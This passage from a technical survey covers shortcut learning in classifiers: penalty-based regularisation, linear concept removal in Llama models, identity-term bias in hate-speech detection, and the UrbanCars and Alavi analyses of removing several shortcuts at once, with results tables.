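| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
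| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 and EYE did worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above. L1 held up at much higher correlations, which Hong and colleagues don't mention in their summary of these results.

Causal effect regularisation penalises each input in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the target. It succeeded throughout, but the researchers had set the effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. This shows that the method works when the shortcut is already known, though identifying it is usually the hard part.

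Results on real data varied. A suitable penalty worked on coloured digits, where known concepts carried most of the information. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut was negation words. Penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on those words also lowered accuracy.

### Removal in pretrained language models

The networks from 2020 were tiny and learned their features from a few hundred or a thousand labelled examples. A pretrained model has already learned many core features from other data, so having few labelled examples should matter less, though it may still affect a probe with thousands of inputs. Weak and corrupted core features remain a problem.

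Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, measured the corruption in Llama models from 2023 and 2024. They wanted to remove gender stereotypes about professions, such as the association between plumbers and men, but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". They compared three projections, all of which prevent a linear classifier from detecting the unwanted concept. SAL projects at right angles to the concept, LEACE changes the activations as little as possible, and their own method, SPLICE, preserves the covariance between the activations and the information to keep.

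The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no effect.

| Model and score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B, factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
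| Llama 3 8B, factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype effect, but SAL also removed most of the factual effect. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect, which on Llama 2 ended up larger than in the original model.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that these three projections lead to the same predictions after the final layer is refitted without a penalty, because they all discard the same directions. The new layer can undo any other distortion but can't recover what was in those directions. With a penalty or without refitting, the three generally give different predictions.

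Removing a spurious feature doesn't always visibly hurt performance. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), erasing a document's language from its embedding (the vector that represents it) improved retrieval of matching summaries of Swiss court cases in every test but one, where retrieval was already perfect. Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender from hiring decisions with little loss on a general exam. In both cases, the removed concept should matter little to the task.

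Another option is to leave the feature in the text and retrain on balanced data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose suspicious text patterns, edit each one out to check whether the classifier relies on it, and retrain the final layer on data balanced for the patterns it relies on. For toxicity detection on a large set of online comments, this matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of a method that needs hand-labelled groups. Checking reliance first also matters, because on movie reviews they found no pattern that the classifier relied on, and correcting for the unused patterns didn't help.

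Current language models still react to identity terms, though less often. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models on 325 hateful sentence templates, changing only the group each sentence mentions. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but changing the group changed the classification for 0.9% to 10.5% of the templates. Two models missed hate against women more often than identically worded hate against other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

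Deleting the identity term would make the verdicts identical, but it would also remove information the task needs. Under that definition, an insult is hate speech only if it targets a protected group, so the term is a core feature that two of these models use unevenly. A better fix would make the models apply the same standard to every group.

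## Images with several shortcuts at once

When Khani and Liang removed a single feature, the earrings label, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others. Photographs often contain several shortcuts, and a classifier that loses one may do worse on images where another is misleading. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

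### Cars, streets and cows

To study it, they built UrbanCars, a collection of composite images with two planted shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each car sits on an urban or country background with another object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the 8,000 training images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 images. The test set is balanced.

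Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the images where both shortcuts mislead, so Li and colleagues also report three gaps. Each gap is accuracy on one kind of mismatched image minus accuracy on a mix of images like that in the training data. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
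| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
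| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever group the network currently does worst on, and subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Both need labels for the shortcut. When given labels for only one shortcut, they nearly closed the gap for that shortcut but made the gap for the other two to four times as large. Two other methods that use shortcut labels also widened the gap for the unlabelled shortcut.

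Labels for both shortcuts helped with both, but subsampling had to shrink every group to the size of the smallest. This left about 80 images in total, so its accuracy on the training mix fell to 71.1%.

JTT trains without shortcut labels. It trains a first network briefly, then gives extra weight to the images that network got wrong. Which shortcut it reduces depends on how long the first network trains. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its mistakes came mostly from relying on the background. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%, and JTT reduced the object gap but widened the background gap.

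In most of these cases, accuracy still improved on the images where both shortcuts mislead. It was 28.4% (97.6 − 69.2) with ordinary training, and Group DRO with background labels raised it to 39.5%. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and wasn't designed to remove either shortcut, lowered it to about 10%.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image, such as cars with swapped backgrounds. Another small classifier sets how much weight each layer gets for a new image. The method closed most of each of the three gaps, but it requires knowing both shortcuts beforehand.

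### The watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and attribution maps showed that a standard network, ResNet-50, focused on the watermark. The test pictures of cartons have no watermark, and the network recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all test pictures.

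To check the maps, the researchers added a similar watermark to every test picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Larger models trained on more data relied on the watermark less, but every model tested still relied on it to some extent. For three versions of CLIP not trained on ImageNet, overall accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points and accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16, perhaps because carton pictures in web data often have watermarks too.

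They then retrained ResNet-50's final layer on pictures in which they had altered one cue at a time. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost when each cue changed at test time and how many it gained on cartons with a watermark.

| Cue altered in training | Loss, watermark | Gain on cartons | Loss, texture | Loss, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
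| Watermark | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues count every increase over the first row as one shortcut replacing another, but most of these increases are tiny. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the rise from 30 to 36 amounts to three pictures. UrbanCars gives much stronger evidence.

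In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a smaller version of ImageNet in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the class. Networks generalised worst when only the background was predictive, best when only the watermark was, and in between when both were. The watermark seems to have reduced the networks' reliance on the background. Zhao and colleagues infer that removing a weak shortcut may push a network towards a stronger one, although this experiment varied the training data and didn't remove a shortcut from a trained network.

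### Adding up the strengths

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains when removing one shortcut makes a classifier perform worse on a group. Alavi removes a shortcut by editing every training image so that the shortcut becomes random, for example by giving each bird a random background, and then training the network on the edited images. Alavi does not ablate anything inside the network.

The theory uses a linear classifier in which each feature has a strength. In one version, the strength is the logarithm of the odds that the feature agrees with the label, so features that agree with it 73%, 82% and 88% of the time have strengths of about 1, 1.5 and 2. For images where the core feature points to the right label, the classifier's margin is

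$$\text{core} + \text{remaining shortcuts that help} - \text{remaining shortcuts that mislead}$$

and the classifier is right if the margin is positive. Removed shortcuts drop out of the sum. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1, the first shortcut 1.5 and the second 2. The table shows the margin for each group.

| Shortcuts removed | Neither misleads | Only the first misleads | Only the second misleads | Both mislead |
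|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| First | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only the second shortcut misleads, the classifier is initially right, with a margin of 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5. Removing the first shortcut makes it wrong, with a margin of 1 − 2 = −1, because the first shortcut had helped offset the second. The worst-case margin still improves from −2.5 to −1, and removing both shortcuts gives every group a margin of +1.

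Alavi proves both parts of this pattern for the linear model:

- Worst-group accuracy never falls as more shortcuts are removed, because the lowest margin is the core strength minus the strengths of all remaining shortcuts.
- A single group can get worse. Removing a shortcut that helps a group lowers its margin by that shortcut's strength, so the classifier goes from right to wrong if the margin was positive but no larger than that strength.

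Removing every shortcut isn't always necessary, because the classifier gets all these groups right once the core feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined.

The usual accuracy figures can be misleading when only one shortcut has been removed. If the four groups in the example are the same size, accuracy is 75% at first, 50% after removing either shortcut and 100% after removing both. Someone who tested one removal on this balanced set would probably undo it, even though it is half of the repair. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show the progress either, since it stays at 0% until both shortcuts are gone.

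In this version of the model, removing the first shortcut doesn't change the second's weight. The gap may therefore widen only because the classifier has lost the first shortcut's help. "Amplify" in the title of Li and colleagues' paper suggests instead that the classifier has come to rely more on the second shortcut, which a wider gap alone doesn't prove. The loss here occurs even with unlimited training examples, whereas the one in Khani and Liang's theory comes from scarce data.

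### Simulations and deep networks

In simulations with 100,000 training examples, the rule was wrong for only 0.39% of 7,680 groups, and all of those were near ties. Of the groups it predicted would get worse, 98.4% did. When Alavi edited only half of the training examples, the shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

For a first test with deep networks, Alavi added four shortcuts to small photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. The ordinary network was right on 99.2% of similar images but had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Averaged over every choice of which shortcuts to remove, worst-group accuracy was 0.1% after removing one, 0.7% after two and 6.3% after three. Removing all four raised it to 70.9%, about the best the network could do from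 the animals alone. Worst-group accuracy fell significantly in two of the 32 steps that removed one more shortcut, but by less than a percentage point each time.

The predictions for single groups mostly held too. Of 512 comparisons, 371 showed a significant change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Where the removed shortcut had been helping and another still misled the network, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. The one prediction that failed was that groups in which none of the remaining shortcuts misled the network would be unaffected. They lost 8.5 points on average, because the network couldn't recognise the animal in some of these images and had relied on the removed shortcut to classify them correctly.

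The second test used a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as well as a background that usually went with the label. Alavi fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and tested it on every bird with each combination of background and watermark.

| Shortcuts removed | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
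| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

The pattern is the same, but the harm is small compared with the gain. With the background removed, the network lost 4 points on images where only the watermark was misleading and gained 27 on images where both were. Unlike in the linear example, removing one shortcut also made the other more influential. Removing the background raised the watermark's average effect on the output from 2.6 to 3.3, and removing the watermark raised the background's from 4.4 to 5.0.

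On UrbanCars, editing both the background and the object reduced all three gaps to about 2 points or less and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. These edits were exact because Alavi assembled the images from separate layers. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy reached only 72.0%. The generator rarely damaged the car or bird, but across the three bird and car datasets only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the real background.

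### Edits that change the core feature

An automatic editor can also change the labelled object by mistake. Suppose it replaces a landbird with a waterbird but keeps the land background, and the checking program accepts the result with its old label, "landbird". Training on this image then teaches the network to ignore the bird and rely on the background.

Alavi calculates how many such mistakes the linear classifier can tolerate. If the core feature agrees with the label with probability $p$ and the remaining shortcuts have a total strength of $R$, the share of wrong edits must stay below

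$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R}}$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is 50% if no shortcuts remain, 24% if the remaining shortcuts have a total strength of 1, and 8% if their total strength is 2. Removing more shortcuts therefore makes training more tolerant of bad edits. The limit can be far lower if the core feature and the remaining shortcuts match the label perfectly in training. In one simulation, a single wrong edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to 0% after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance.

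Deep networks were also most fragile when a shortcut remained. On the watermarked birds, with only the background removed, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were wrong. With both shortcuts removed, the same error rate lowered it only from 98.2% to 96.8%, but when 20% of the edits were wrong, the network classified every bird as a landbird. Alavi's original limits for these networks were too generous (10% and 50%). Adjusting them because only 21% of the birds are waterbirds gives 3% and 21%, which fit much better, though Alavi made this correction after seeing the results. On the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp limit.

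Alavi avoided the problem by inspecting just 50 accepted edits of each type and discarding the type that swapped the birds. Worst-group accuracy on the watermarked birds was 98.2% with this check and 85.6% without it.

### Consequences for ablation

Ablating a shortcut should also remove whatever help it gave. In Alavi's linear model with balanced labels, mean-ablating a shortcut leads to the same decisions as retraining on edited images, because both leave the other features with the same relative weights. Deep networks aren't linear, but in the cat-and-dog networks the four shortcuts' effects on the output were nearly additive. Summing the separate effects for each image predicted group accuracy almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). Anyone who ablates one shortcut should therefore measure accuracy for every combination of the known shortcuts, and shouldn't reject an ablation just because accuracy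 fell in one group.

How researchers measure a feature's influence also matters. With eight shortcuts in the cat-and-dog images, changing any one of them almost never changed the prediction, because the combined effect of the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured the change in the output found all eight in every run. The chest X-ray study of attention heads by Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted changed predictions, so it could have missed a real effect for the same reason.

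Alavi's tests also show the need for a realistic control. At first, Alavi counted an edit as evidence of a shortcut if it changed the output more than a slight change in brightness or blur did. Of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one land background with another, 10 met that standard. None passed once Alavi compared edits with placebos of the same kind. For ablation, the equivalent control would be to remove random features about as active as the flagged ones.

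One round of attribution may not be enough if the network is retrained. In one cat-and-dog run, the stripes had almost no effect on the original network's output (0.08), so attribution scores would have given little reason to flag them. After Alavi removed the other three shortcuts and retrained the network, the stripes' effect rose to 2.97. SHIFT's last step retrains the probe on the same biased biographies, which could bring out a second shortcut in the same way.

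It is less clear whether ablation followed by retraining makes the remaining shortcuts more influential. The closest evidence comes from CLIP, where the watermark's effect rose from 2.6 to 4.0 when Alavi fine-tuned the whole image encoder with random backgrounds. When only a new final layer was trained, the effect fell from 5.6 to 4.9, but accuracy on images where the watermark was misleading also dropped, from 96.2% to 89.5%. These comparisons are rough because the scale of the outputs varies between networks, but they suggest that losing a helpful shortcut is enough to lower a group's accuracy, even if the remaining shortcut doesn't become more influential.

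The guarantee about worst-group accuracy may not hold here, because it assumes that removing a shortcut leaves the core feature intact. Ablation often damages the core feature, as projection did with the skin photographs. In the linear model, ablating a shortcut raises the lowest margin by the shortcut's strength minus any strength the core feature loses, so ablating a weak shortcut can lower that margin.

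The results on wrongly accepted edits also need separate tests. The nearest equivalent is a person flagging a core feature as spurious. Without retraining, that mistake removes the feature's contribution but doesn't train the network on false information. With retraining on biased data, the network would probably put more weight on the remaining shortcuts. A good test on UrbanCars would be to ablate the background and object features separately and then together, with and without retraining, and report accuracy for all eight groups.
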